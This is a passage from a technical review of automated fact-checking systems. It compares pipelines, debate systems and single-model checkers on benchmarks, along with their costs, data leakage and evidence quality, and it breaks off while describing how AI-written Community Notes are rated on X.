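If the verdict is "not enough information", DEFAME goes back to planning, for at most three rounds. AgentFact also searches again when its confidence is low, but DEFAME has no confidence score, so any definite verdict ends the search, however thin the evidence. Braun and colleagues examined 119 wrong verdicts and list premature judgment among the common causes. In some cases, DEFAME called a claim supported as soon as it found any picture matching the claim's text, even though it was not the picture in the post. The most frequent error was confusing neighbouring labels such as "refuted"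 and "misleading", which does less harm.

One test claim was that a picture showed the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, being dragged into a car after he was shot. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step from memory, rejected the claim for lack of evidence. The shooting took place in May 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff. DEFAME found reports from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera and answered "supported". Its geolocation tool had suggested Poland or the Czech Republic, but DEFAME rightly gave that little weight.

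The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs, all with GPT-4o. VERITE is a set of photographs with true or misleading captions, and its scores here are for true-or-false classification only.

| Test set | Always the commonest label | GPT-4o from memory | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims up to 2021) | 61.0% | 62.1% | 70.5% |
| VERITE (claims from 2001 to January 2023) | 66.2% | 78.7% | 83.9% |
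| ClaimReview2024+ (fact-checks from November 2023 on) | 43.0% | 35.2% | 69.7% |

DEFAME led by 5 to 8 points on claims that GPT-4o could have read about in training, and by 34.5 points on claims that were too new for it. When Braun and colleagues limited DEFAME to one round in an ablation, it still scored 63.3% on ClaimReview2024+, so a single pass with search supplied about 28 of the 34.5 points and the loop the other 6.4.

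The loop helps more on some test sets than others. Limiting DEFAME to one round lowered its score by 11.5 points on MOCHEG, another set of fact-checked claims, but by only 1.1 on VERITE. The 6.4-point drop on ClaimReview2024+, which has 300 claims, could be chance, but the MOCHEG drop is hard to dismiss. This seems to contradict *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise*, in which extra searches did not help, but in one of that paper's two tests a single search had already found complete evidence for nearly every claim. DEFAME reads at most three pages per search, which leaves more for a second round to find.

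Planning mostly reduced the number of searches. When Braun and colleagues replaced it with a fixed schedule that ran every tool once, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.7 points, but searches per claim on VERITE rose from 2.2 to 5.2.

DEFAME's high score on recent claims may be hard to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues ran its published code with GPT-4o on the 199 ClaimReview2024+ claims that have explicit dates, accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 69.7% on all 300 claims in the original test. The smaller sample, changes in the web and leakage in the original test could each explain part of the drop. Leakage was possible because Braun and colleagues used the date of the fact-check whenever a claim had no date of its own, so the system could retrieve pages published between the claim and its fact-check.

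### AgentFact against two rivals

Xu and colleagues compared AgentFact with DEFAME and with LEMMA, a 2024 system that adds web searches to a vision-language model. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini (2024) with the same search engine and ten results per query. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1 on a scale of 100.

| Test set | LEMMA | DEFAME | AgentFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-Post | 42.1 / 39.9 | 46.5 / 43.4 | 57.8 / 48.7 |
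| ClaimReview2024+ | 14.5 / 15.0 | 52.1 / 29.6 | 67.0 / 50.7 |
| MOCHEG (1,000 claims) | 37.5 / 26.2 | 46.0 / 44.4 | 48.2 / 49.7 |
| NewsCLIPpings (1,000 pairs) | 58.2 / 51.1 | 60.8 / 60.3 | 59.7 / 56.0 |

AgentFact has a clear lead on RW-Post and ClaimReview2024+. Its lead on RW-Post may be partly because Xu and colleagues built that dataset and developed AgentFact's prompts on part of it. But its lead is wider on ClaimReview2024+, which comes from DEFAME's developers. On MOCHEG, the difference in accuracy between AgentFact and DEFAME is small enough to be due to chance.

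Using GPT-4o-mini may put DEFAME at a disadvantage. In Braun and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini cut DEFAME's accuracy from 69.7% to 47.7% on ClaimReview2024+, but only from 70.5% to 68.8% on AVeriTeC. The comparison therefore shows which pipeline works better with a weak model, and the order could change with a strong one.

NewsCLIPpings pairs news photographs with captions, and the system must say whether the two belong together. Guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 59.7% is poor. Sniffer, a 2024 detector for this kind of mismatch, reached 86.5%, and an older detector called CCN reached 84.7%. Sniffer's developers trained it on NewsCLIPpings, which gave it a large advantage that it might lose on pictures from elsewhere. The task is also hard for a search-based checker, because a caption can be true but describe a different photograph. A text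 search will then confirm the caption without revealing the mismatch.

### Would one fixed answer do as well?

On RW-Post, AgentFact's accuracy has to compete with a program that calls every claim false. The share of false claims follows from the scores that Xu and colleagues published for GPT-4o-mini alone. Accuracy is the average of the recall on each label, weighted by how common the label is. Let $f$, $t$ and $u$ be the shares of false, true and unproven claims. The model's scores without evidence and with it give two equations, and the shares must add up to 1:

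$$\begin{aligned}7.5f+76.2t+49.3u&=30.6\\84.0f+95.6t+31.0u&=84.5\\f+t+u&=1\end{aligned}$$

Solving the equations gives label shares of about 64% false, 30% true and 6% unproven. The equations did not use the weighted F1 scores that Xu and colleagues report, so those scores can serve as a check. Averaging the published F1 scores for the three labels, weighted by these shares, gives exactly the reported values of 25.4 and 85.1.

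| On RW-Post | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 64 | 50 | 26 |
| LEMMA | 42.1 | 45.6 | 39.9 |
| DEFAME | 46.5 | 51.4 | 43.4 |
| AgentFact | 57.8 | 65.5 | 48.7 |

All three systems have lower accuracy than a baseline that gives every claim the same verdict, but higher macro-F1. They misjudge some false claims that the baseline gets right, but they also recognise some true ones, which a checker must do to be useful. Still, the 57.8% figure alone makes AgentFact look better than it is.

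On AVeriTeC's development set, giving every claim the same fixed answer scores 61.0%. DEFAME and SkillCheck score higher with every model that Chen and colleagues tried. Even DEFAME's lowest score, 66.9% with the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026), has a 95% confidence interval starting at 62.7%. On macro-F1, the fixed answer scores 19, DEFAME with GPT-4o 43.9 and SkillCheck 50.2.

The result on ClaimReview2024+ is less clear, because the dataset has four labels and Xu and colleagues scored it with three. If they counted "misleading" claims as false, always answering "false" would be right 63% of the time, only a little below AgentFact's accuracy of 67.0%. AgentFact's macro-F1 of 50.7 would still be about twice that of always answering "false".

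### One call against many

Competitions give better evidence than papers in which developers test their own systems, because the organisers score all entries on the same hidden claims. InFact, a pipeline, won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition run by Schlichtkrull and colleagues. It is a version of DEFAME that writes ten questions about the claim, searches for an answer to each and combines the answers.

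A year later, the winning system used a single language model call. Akhtar and colleagues had limited entries to open models, one graphics processor with 23 GB of memory, and an average of one minute per claim. Ullrich and Drchal (2025) describe the winning system in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*. It is almost the same as their third-placed entry from 2024. It picks ten varied segments of the knowledge store, using the method that their AVerImaTeC entry later reused, and adds the text before and after each. The combined text can reach 60,000 characters, or about 33 pages. Qwen3-14B (2025) reads it along with a few worked examples, then writes up to ten questions with answers and sources and rates each of the four verdicts from 1 to 5, all in one call. The system chooses the verdict with the highest rating.

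The winning system scored 33.2% on a metric that counts a verdict only if the evidence was adequate. HUMANE, which used several models in sequence, came second with 27.1%. FZIGOT, the iterative entry, came fourth with 24.4%. It generated questions in rounds with Qwen2.5-14B (2024), dropped near-duplicates, and started another round if the verdict was "not enough evidence". Its questions matched the annotators' questions best by a wide margin, with a recall of 0.36 against the winner's 0.20. But its questions and answers together covered less of the annotators' evidence than the winner's did (0.40 against 0.48).

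Ullrich and Drchal attribute their win mainly to how much text the model reads, since the organisers' baseline and some other systems worked with single sentences. Making only one call also left time for a fairly large model without the compression most rivals used to fit the limits. Under a fixed time limit, each additional call requires a smaller model or less text.

However, the competition did not quite compare systems at equal running time. The winning system took 54 seconds per claim, close to the limit, and FZIGOT took 19. The ranking also depends on the scoring method. Under the word-matching score from 2024, the organisers' baseline would have come first with 0.50, and the winner, with 0.41, would have trailed three of the other entries. The organisers had replaced that score because it hardly agreed with human ratings of the evidence, so the new ranking deserves more trust.

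Cao and colleagues ran the AVerImaTeC competition on image claims in early 2026 without such limits on models. The table lists the entries whose designs the organisers describe.

| Team | Main model | Asks new questions after reading earlier answers? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | yes | 0.5455 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | no | 0.5369 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 (2025) | no, one call in total | 0.3466 |
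| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | no | 0.2557 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | yes | 0.2358 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | no | 0.1136 |

HUMANE beat ADA-AGGR by three claims out of 352. The other iterative system, REVEAL, came fifth with a small model. As Cao and colleagues point out, no team ran the same system with and without iteration, so the table doesn't show whether iteration helps. HUMANE also had more text to search because it re-extracted the knowledge store's pages with a better tool.

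Ullrich and Drchal's AIC CTU fell well behind the top two systems, despite using GPT-5.1, a strong model. Its evidence score was 0.33, against 0.54 for HUMANE and 0.46 for ADA-AGGR. Part of the gap may come from how it presented its evidence. In Ullrich and Drchal's tests on the 152 development claims, joining each answer to its question, instead of submitting only the answers, raised the score from 0.31 to 0.39 with no change to the searches.

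ADA-AGGR's developers also tested the step of the usual pipeline in which a model answers questions about the evidence. Their system used this step only to choose images. Removing it made the system much faster and lowered its score only slightly.

Most claims in both competitions are refuted, so the entrants may have gained little by telling verdicts apart. HUMANE earned credit on 57% of refuted claims, which make up 78.1% of the AVerImaTeC test. If it had submitted the same evidence and answered "refuted" every time, it would have scored at least 0.57 × 0.781, or about 0.45. Its actual verdicts therefore added at most 0.10. By the same calculation, the 2025 AVeriTeC winner would have scored at least 0.29 by always answering "refuted", and it actually scored 0.33. These competitions mainly rank systems by the evidence they find. Ullrich and Drchal themselves call the AVerImaTeC score a problematic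 guide to real-world performance.

### Agents that argue

A single agent that leans towards one verdict may look only for support. Debate systems try to prevent this by making some agents argue the other side. He and colleagues tested the idea with DebateCV while holding the evidence fixed, which is the comparison most pipelines lack. Compared with a single call, a debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.2 points, to 57.4%, with retrieved evidence and by 11.6 points with evidence that people had selected. The debate therefore helped more when there was good evidence to argue about. (Chen and colleagues' 65.4% for the same method probably comes from the later, 2026 version of the DebateCV paper.)

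Training the single model removed most of the pipelines' advantage. After He and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on AVeriTeC, it scored 70.2% in a single call with retrieved evidence, equal to DEFAME with GPT-4o. Adding a debate raised the score by only 1.8 points, or nine claims out of 500. Some of the trained model's accuracy may come from learning which labels are common in AVeriTeC, but the result shows that GPT-4o without training on the task is a weak baseline for testing whether pipelines beat a single model.

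In DebateCV, the debaters can share one model and therefore its blind spots. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues) describes CARP, a 2026 system that assigns different language models to two opposing teams. CARP first splits the claim into parts and draws a graph of the people and things they share. This lets it replace a phrase like "this movie" with a description that makes sense by itself. A planner decides which parts to check first and which can share a search. One team then argues that each part is true, and the other argues that it is false. Each team reviews the other's case and corrects its own, and a moderator gives the verdict.

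Lo and colleagues report significant gains over single agents and over multi-agent systems that use one model, especially on complex claims. The gain over same-model systems could come from the opposition between the teams or from combining information from several models. The test sets, HOVER and FEVEROUS, consist of claims written from Wikipedia. CARP chooses between only two labels and answers "refuted" when the evidence is inconclusive. This misses one of the more promising uses of debate, since the failure of both teams to make a case is a natural sign of "not enough evidence".

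### A small model in many steps

ClaimCheck uses Qwen3-4B (2025), a model small enough for a home graphics card, in a pipeline modelled on DEFAME's. The pipeline plans searches, summarises each page, combines the summaries, searches again if evidence is missing, and gives a verdict. It reached 76.4% on AVeriTeC's development set, where it searched the live web but used only pages dated before the claim.

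The fairest comparison in the same study is with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini using OpenAI's web search tool. GPT-4o scored 74.6% and GPT-4o-mini scored 70.4%. The tool did not accept a cutoff date, and GPT-4o often retrieved the fact-checks that AVeriTeC's labels come from. ClaimCheck and GPT-4o differed by 1.8 points, or nine claims, so neither clearly won, although GPT-4o is much larger and could sometimes read the answer.

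ClaimCheck attributes this to its design, but an ablation suggests that most of it comes from the model's reasoning mode, in which it writes out long chains of thought before answering. On a sample of 100 claims, the full system scored 75.0% with this mode on and 54.0% with it off. Qwen3-4B with no evidence scored 52.0% on the full set, so the web search and separate steps added almost nothing without the reasoning mode. Turning the mode off in one module at a time lowered the score most for the verdict (10 points) and for summarising pages (9 points), although with 100 claims those drops could be partly chance.

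Qwen3-32B, a larger version of the model, did no better, scoring 76.0% on the 100 claims. OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) scored only 67.0%, which the developers think is probably because they had written the prompts for Qwen3. If they refined those prompts on the same development claims, the 76.4% is somewhat too high. A pipeline's scores can evidently be as sensitive to its prompts as GPT-4o's closed-book scores are.

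### What a check costs

The table gives the cost of model calls for one claim, without search fees, and the time taken. VERITE and AVerImaTeC claims include pictures.

| System | Model | Test set | Model cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call from memory | GPT-4o | VERITE | under $0.01 | 6 seconds |
| DEFAME | GPT-4o | VERITE | $0.13 | 4 min 14 s |
| DEFAME | GPT-4o-mini | VERITE | under $0.01 | 3 min 13 s |
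| DEFAME | GPT-4o | AVeriTeC | $0.0111 | 43 seconds |
| SkillCheck | GPT-4o | AVeriTeC | $0.0703 | 51 seconds |
| DEFAME | GPT-4o-mini | AVeriTeC | $0.0007 | 43 seconds |
| SkillCheck | GPT-4o-mini | AVeriTeC | $0.0043 | 53 seconds |
| AIC CTU, one call | GPT-5.1 | AVerImaTeC | $0.013 | processed in batches |
| ClaimCheck | Qwen3-4B | AVeriTeC | own hardware | 66 to 79 seconds |

All of this is cheap compared with a human fact-check, which Braun and colleagues estimate takes about a working day. They add that DEFAME's fact-checks are not as good as a human's. The costs matter on a social network, where there are millions of claims.

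Cost per additional correct verdict is a more informative measure. On VERITE, DEFAME costs about 12 cents more per claim than GPT-4o alone and gets 5.2 more claims right per 100, so each extra correct verdict costs about $2.40. SkillCheck's gain over DEFAME costs about $1.50 per extra correct verdict with GPT-4o and less than 8 cents with GPT-4o-mini.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that SkillCheck with GPT-4o-mini beats DEFAME with GPT-4o by 3.4 points and costs 61% less. The saving comes entirely from the cheaper model, since SkillCheck costs about six times as much as DEFAME when both use the same one. Even that ratio is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues count about 3,000 input tokens per claim for DEFAME with GPT-4o, which seems very low for a system that makes several calls and reads several pages. Braun and colleagues counted 48,000 on VERITE, though the pictures account for some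 of the difference.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a pipeline with a current model that has built-in search and the same budget. Chen and colleagues ran DEFAME and SkillCheck on two open models from 2026, but they did not test either model in a single call with the same evidence. Their single-model results are GPT-4o's closed-book scores from 2024.

Usmanova and colleagues' search loop used a strong 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it at most 11 passages per claim. GPT-4o with OpenAI's search tool had far better access to the web, but its searches had no date limit.

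A fair test would let a single agent use as many tokens as the pipeline, under the same date limits. DEFAME uses 48,000 input tokens per VERITE claim, enough to read about 11 average pages from AVeriTeC's 2025 knowledge store in full.

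## Does a correct verdict mean a sound check?

AgentFact was right to reject the claim that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians awaiting execution in China, but its check would not convince a sceptical reader. It rejected the claim because its own image analyst had scored the picture "100% miscaptioned" and because it had found no supporting evidence. Its sources were a stock-photo search page and a general text on corruption, neither of which identified the picture. The human fact-checker identified the event as a 2004 sentencing rally.

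Xu and colleagues call this weak contextual grounding and found it in other cases too. AgentFact reasoned in much the same way about the Live Aid photograph, taking a lack of confirmation as proof that a true claim was false. Most claims in RW-Post are false, so a checker that treats missing support as disproof will often reach the correct verdict through unsound reasoning.

### Rating the explanations

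Xu and colleagues had three annotators rate explanations for 40 RW-Post claims without knowing their source. The explanations came from AgentFact, the rival system LEMMA, and Snopes articles that GPT-4o had condensed into short rationales. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Snopes rationale | AgentFact | LEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is supported and valid | 0.969 | 0.767 | 0.445 |
| Evidence is real, relevant and correctly used | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.796 |
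| Explanation justifies the label | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.429 |

The paper's text describes lower scores as better, but its table marks higher scores as better, and only the table's version fits the near-perfect scores of the Snopes rationales. AgentFact rarely invented or misused evidence. It lost more points when reasoning from the evidence to a conclusion.

These averages include both right and wrong verdicts. AgentFact's lead over LEMMA may partly reflect its higher accuracy, since a wrong label is hard to justify. But AgentFact's score for justifying the label is well above its 57.8% accuracy on the whole test, so the annotators probably found some wrong verdicts at least partly convincing.

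Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, looked only at the reasoning behind correct verdicts. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B 84 false health claims, each with the full text of the real study it misrepresents. GPT-5 then split each explanation into units containing what the study did and found, how the claim departs from it, and the fallacy involved, such as hasty generalisation. The researchers compared these units with expert reviews from the website Health Feedback.

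The models' reasoning matched the expert's on only 32.1% of claims for GPT-5, 15.5% for Qwen and 8.3% for Claude. But reasoning that differs from the expert's can also be valid. On a claim about hydroxychloroquine, for example, a model identified the same fallacy as the expert and also noticed that the claim left out relevant findings. Between 80 and 87% of the units of reasoning either matched the expert's or passed a check that they were grounded in the study, relevant and sufficient. The other 13 to 20% failed, although the verdict was right.

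The true failure rate may be higher, because the three models also judged relevance and sufficiency, and a researcher who knew which model had written what rechecked the units that had failed the grounding test. That recheck raised the share of units counted as grounded by 12 to 32 percentage points.

The models also gave the right verdict more often without any source text. From memory, they labeled 77 to 85% of the claims incorrect. With the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 and Qwen fell to about 74%, and Claude to 45%. Claude endorsed 39% of the false claims when given the study that contradicts them, compared with 13% from memory. The Health Feedback reviews may have been in the models' training data, or the models may tend to reject dubious health claims. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it contains no true claims.

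### Articles written by agents

Human fact-checkers also have to explain their findings to the public. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney and colleagues, 2025) describes QRAFT, a system developed with professional fact-checkers that uses three agents to write these explanations as articles. QRAFT receives the claim, the verdict and the evidence, so it doesn't check the claim itself. A planner takes notes on each document and writes an outline, a writer drafts the article, and the planner can send the draft back up to five times. An editor then asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and lists changes, for up to five rounds.

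Professional fact-checkers rated articles on 12 climate claims without knowing where the articles came from, and a language model scored articles on 1,227 claims. Both used a five-point scale. Storm is an agent system designed to write Wikipedia-style articles.

| Author | Evidence presentation (automatic judge) | Evidence presentation (experts) | Publishability (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 4.11 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
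| Storm | 4.32 | 3.29 | 2.00 |
| QRAFT | 4.56 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Human fact-checker | not rated | 4.79 | 4.83 |

The experts rated all three automatic systems far below the human articles. QRAFT's lead of 0.09 in publishability over a single prompt is too small to be meaningful with 12 claims, and the experts preferred the single prompt's presentation of evidence. The automatic judge ranked the three systems in a different order and scored them all higher. The experts and the judge rated different sets of claims, but a developer who relied on the judge alone would have concluded that the extra agents had nearly solved the problem.

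The experts said that QRAFT's facts were relevant but that it failed to build them into an argument for the verdict. It also presented some statements as generally true when they held only in a particular context. AgentFact had a similar weakness, scoring well on handling evidence but lower on reasoning from it. In interviews before the test, one fact-checker had warned that language models make up arguments to fit a verdict. QRAFT runs that risk because it starts from the verdict.

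QRAFT reduced invented citations. Of the web addresses it cited, 1.3% were not in the evidence it had received, compared with 2.3% for the single prompt. But an expert still has to check every argument against its source, and the fact-checkers said a complete QRAFT draft saved them little time. They found it useful mainly for ideas about structure.

### Claims without a clear answer

A system that reasons poorly can still do well on plainly false claims, but it is less likely to get uncertain claims right by luck. The table gives scores by verdict for the AVerImaTeC competition, which counts a verdict only if the evidence is good enough.

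| Entry | Refuted (275 claims) | Not enough evidence (21) | Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| XxP | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| REVEAL | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| fv | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

HUMANE's 0.29 on conflicting evidence comes from two correct claims. The baseline, which came last overall, did best on "not enough evidence" with four correct. With so few claims, the order of the systems in the last two columns is meaningless, but they clearly did poorly on both labels in general. Developers also have little incentive to fix this, because a system that never used either label would lose at most 8% of the total score. The training set has only about six claims with conflicting evidence.

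The design of these systems makes the problem worse. AgentFact and DEFAME both treat an uncertain verdict as a reason to search again and a definite one as a reason to stop. Extra rounds help if the missing evidence exists, but otherwise each one gives the model another chance to mistake insufficient evidence for proof. If that chance is 20% per round and the rounds are independent, the model would give a wrong, definite verdict within three rounds 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

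False and unproven claims are also hard to tell apart by searching for contradictions. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examines how PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers relied on evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases (27%). In 49, they found out what the claim was based on and showed that this basis was wrong, misread or not credible. In five, they pointed out that no trusted evidence supported the claim.

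One of their examples is a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Nobody had published a statement that vaccine production would spare sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A system that only compares the claim with search results will find neither support nor contradiction, so it has to guess between "refuted" and "not enough evidence". SkillCheck's opposite verdicts on the Barrett remark and the Nigerian statistic may have the same cause.

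When evidence conflicts, the system has to retain two credible findings and decide that neither settles the matter. To detect cherry-picking, it has to find a fact that the claim omits, such as the rise in US emissions in 2018. Both tasks are difficult for a system that stops as soon as it has a confident answer.

### How well do the scores measure evidence?

Counting a verdict only when its evidence is good should expose lucky guesses, if the evidence score is reliable. To test the score, Cao and colleagues asked the five teams that had written papers on their AVerImaTeC entries to rate samples of one another's evidence. Two teams rated each sample from 0 to 5 for how fully it covered the annotators' evidence. The organisers then compared these ratings with Gemma-3-27B's automatic scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the samples in the same order and 0 if the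 orders are unrelated.

The correlation between the human raters was 0.50, so people agree only moderately on what good evidence is. The correlation between the automatic score and the human ratings was 0.31. For evidence from the winning team, HUMANE, it was 0.06, so the score was almost unrelated to quality as people judged it. For REVEAL, it was 0.58. Cao and colleagues attribute HUMANE's result to its text-only evidence, because the reference evidence sometimes includes the claim's own image. Gemma marked the missing image as a fault, but many raters thought the text was sufficient.

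This matters when comparing pipelines with single calls. AIC CTU, the single-call entry, finished far behind ADA-AGGR, but human raters gave AIC CTU's evidence a higher score for coverage, 3.84 against 3.5. HUMANE's evidence was rated highest, at 4.0. The organisers chose the samples to cover the full range of automatic scores, so these averages may not represent each team's typical evidence. They still suggest that some of AIC CTU's deficit came from the scoring.

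### Two kinds of leakage

A sound check must also rely on what could be known when the claim appeared. In April 2020, Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. In May 2021, it allowed them again because the hypothesis was starting to attract serious attention. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use this case to distinguish two ways a system can benefit from hindsight. The system may retrieve a page published after the claim, or its backbone model may have learned the outcome in training.

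Developers use two filters to try to keep systems from retrieving a claim's published verdict. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the QuanTemp++ test set, uses both. It excludes more than 150 fact-checking sites and adds Google's "before:" operator to each query so that the search returns only pages dated before the claim.

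The date filter is unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested it on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, fetching about 100 pages for each. A third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong clues to the answer, and for 41% a page stated it outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, with 81% and 55%. The later information got in by four routes:

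- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer stories.** A 2016 article carried a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of US-Iran conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war revealed that none had broken out by 2024.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

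The language model that judged the pages agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample, so the percentages are approximate. Fact-checking systems also read far fewer than 100 pages per claim, so they have fewer chances to encounter a leak. But El Lahib and colleagues found more leakage for older cutoff dates, with 46% of pages affected for 2021 and 27% for 2025, and AVeriTeC's development claims date from 2020 or earlier. A knowledge store may not solve the problem. Cao and colleagues used date-restricted Google searches for AVerImaTeC's, but downloaded the pages as they stood when they built the store, including any updates made after the cutoff date.

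Lu and Setiawan measured the effect using AVeriTeC's evidence. They recovered publication dates for 2,232 of the annotators' answers and found that 19% came from pages published after the claim, although the dataset's rules exclude such pages. They had Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, label 2,513 claims as supported or refuted. The model labeled 75.3% correctly with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence that clearly predated the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence.

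The 6.3-point difference is an upper estimate of the advantage from hindsight, because the stricter condition also removes pages with no recoverable date. It left no evidence for 54% of the claims, because every page was late or undated. On the remaining claims, the difference was 3.1 points, which Lu and Setiawan treat as the most that hindsight could have added. That limit applies only to claims that kept some evidence. On the claims that lost all of it, the difference was 9.0 points, and some of that could be hindsight too.

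Search filters cannot remove what a model learned in training. To look for memorised outcomes, Lu and Setiawan replaced the names, places and dates in 2,554 claims with neutral labels and asked Qwen3-14B to judge them without evidence. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the model recognised only 13% of true claims, down from 42%, and rejected 94% of false ones, up from 85%. With the names hidden, it called almost everything false, and its accuracy stayed close to the original because 68% of the claims were false.

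Hiding names also removes information that any checker would need, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training data ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims were made. With names hidden, its recognition of true claims rose from 39% to 69%. GPT-2-XL is a poor comparison because it is so weak that it scored below a program that always answers "false". A better sign of memory is that hiding the names lowered Qwen's confidence three times as much on true claims as on false ones, while GPT-2-XL's confidence shifted about equally on both. The test does not show whether Qwen had seen a fact-check of the claim or only news reports of the event.

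### Claims newer than the model

Testing a model on claims made after its training ended reduces the chance that it remembers the answer. AVerImaTeC has only 22 claims from after January 2025, the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is HUMANE's backbone model. HUMANE scored 0.73 on those claims and 0.53 on the others. This gives no sign that memory helped, but the score on the 22 claims has a standard error of about 0.1.

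New claims are not always new to a model, either. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had covered between October and December 2025. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to write a fact-checking article on each claim from memory. They then used GPT-4o-mini to extract the evidence from these articles and from the fact-checkers' own, and compared the two sets on three similarity measures. They counted a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if the similarity passed the threshold on all three measures. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims were potentially contaminated.

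Some of these claims concern old events. One, published in December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough did this in 2022. Checking other claims only requires combining known facts. The claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028 fails because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

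This idea of contamination is much broader than having seen the answer. It can include background knowledge that a human fact-checker could legitimately use, such as the minimum age for senators. The measure also flagged fewer claims for the model with the later knowledge cutoff, 17% for GPT-5.2 (August 2025) compared with 23% for GPT-4o-mini (October 2023). It may partly detect claims whose evidence is easy to guess.

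He and colleagues then ran DEFAME with each model and found that macro-F1 was up to 11.34 points higher on flagged claims than on unflagged ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on the rest, though GPT-5.2 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by only 0.2 points. Prior knowledge seems to have made the search easier, even with web search available. Gemini 3.0 Pro switched to a new line of enquiry 1.2 times per flagged claim and 1.5 times per unflagged one.

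The 11-point gap overstates how much a published score is inflated, because flagged claims make up a minority of the test and may be easier for any checker. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the most affected model, 29% of claims were flagged and accuracy on them was 10.9 points higher, which raises its overall accuracy by about 3.2 points. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the same calculation gives 1 point.

Only 154 of the 901 claims had no flags for any of the six models on any measure. On these claims, DEFAME's macro-F1 ranged from 39% with GPT-4o-mini to 56% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Its accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%, below the 68% from labeling every claim refuted.

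## How do these systems perform outside the benchmarks?

One way to rule out leakage is to check claims on the day they appear, before anyone has published a verdict. Arya and colleagues did this with RealTiCheck, their pipeline for recent claims. For six days, they paid seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. They compared the system's verdicts with the professionals'.

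In this trial, RealTiCheck had a precision of 0.88 when 75% of the articles had to back a claim, and an F1 of 0.83 when only 25% did. Both figures cover only the "supported" label, and they look better the more common that label is. A program that called every claim supported would have an F1 of 0.67 if half the claims were supported and 0.82 if 70% were. The 0.83 is therefore impressive only if true claims were not a large majority, but they might be in a day's news.

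The professionals did not always agree with one another. On claims where they were unanimous, RealTiCheck's F1 was higher, at 0.87, but those claims were probably also easier, which may explain part of the difference. Most benchmarks cannot show such disagreement because each claim has a verdict from only one organisation. Arya and colleagues cite a study in which only 6.5% of Snopes and PolitiFact claims from 2016 to 2022 matched.

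### How an AI-written note reaches readers on X

Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking programme on the social network X, supplies far more data. A contributor writes a short note with a source link, and other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An open-source algorithm then measures agreement between raters who usually disagree. If there is enough, the note gets the status Helpful and everyone sees it under the post. Otherwise it becomes Not Helpful or stays at Needs More Ratings, and only contributors see it.

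AI accounts have been able to propose notes since September 2025, and people still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the rules from inside X's Community Notes team. An AI account receives posts that users have flagged, for instance by requesting a note. It must first write 50 trial notes with working links and neutral wording. After that, its daily quota depends on a hit rate over the previous 14 days:

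$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{H-N}{H+N+U}$$

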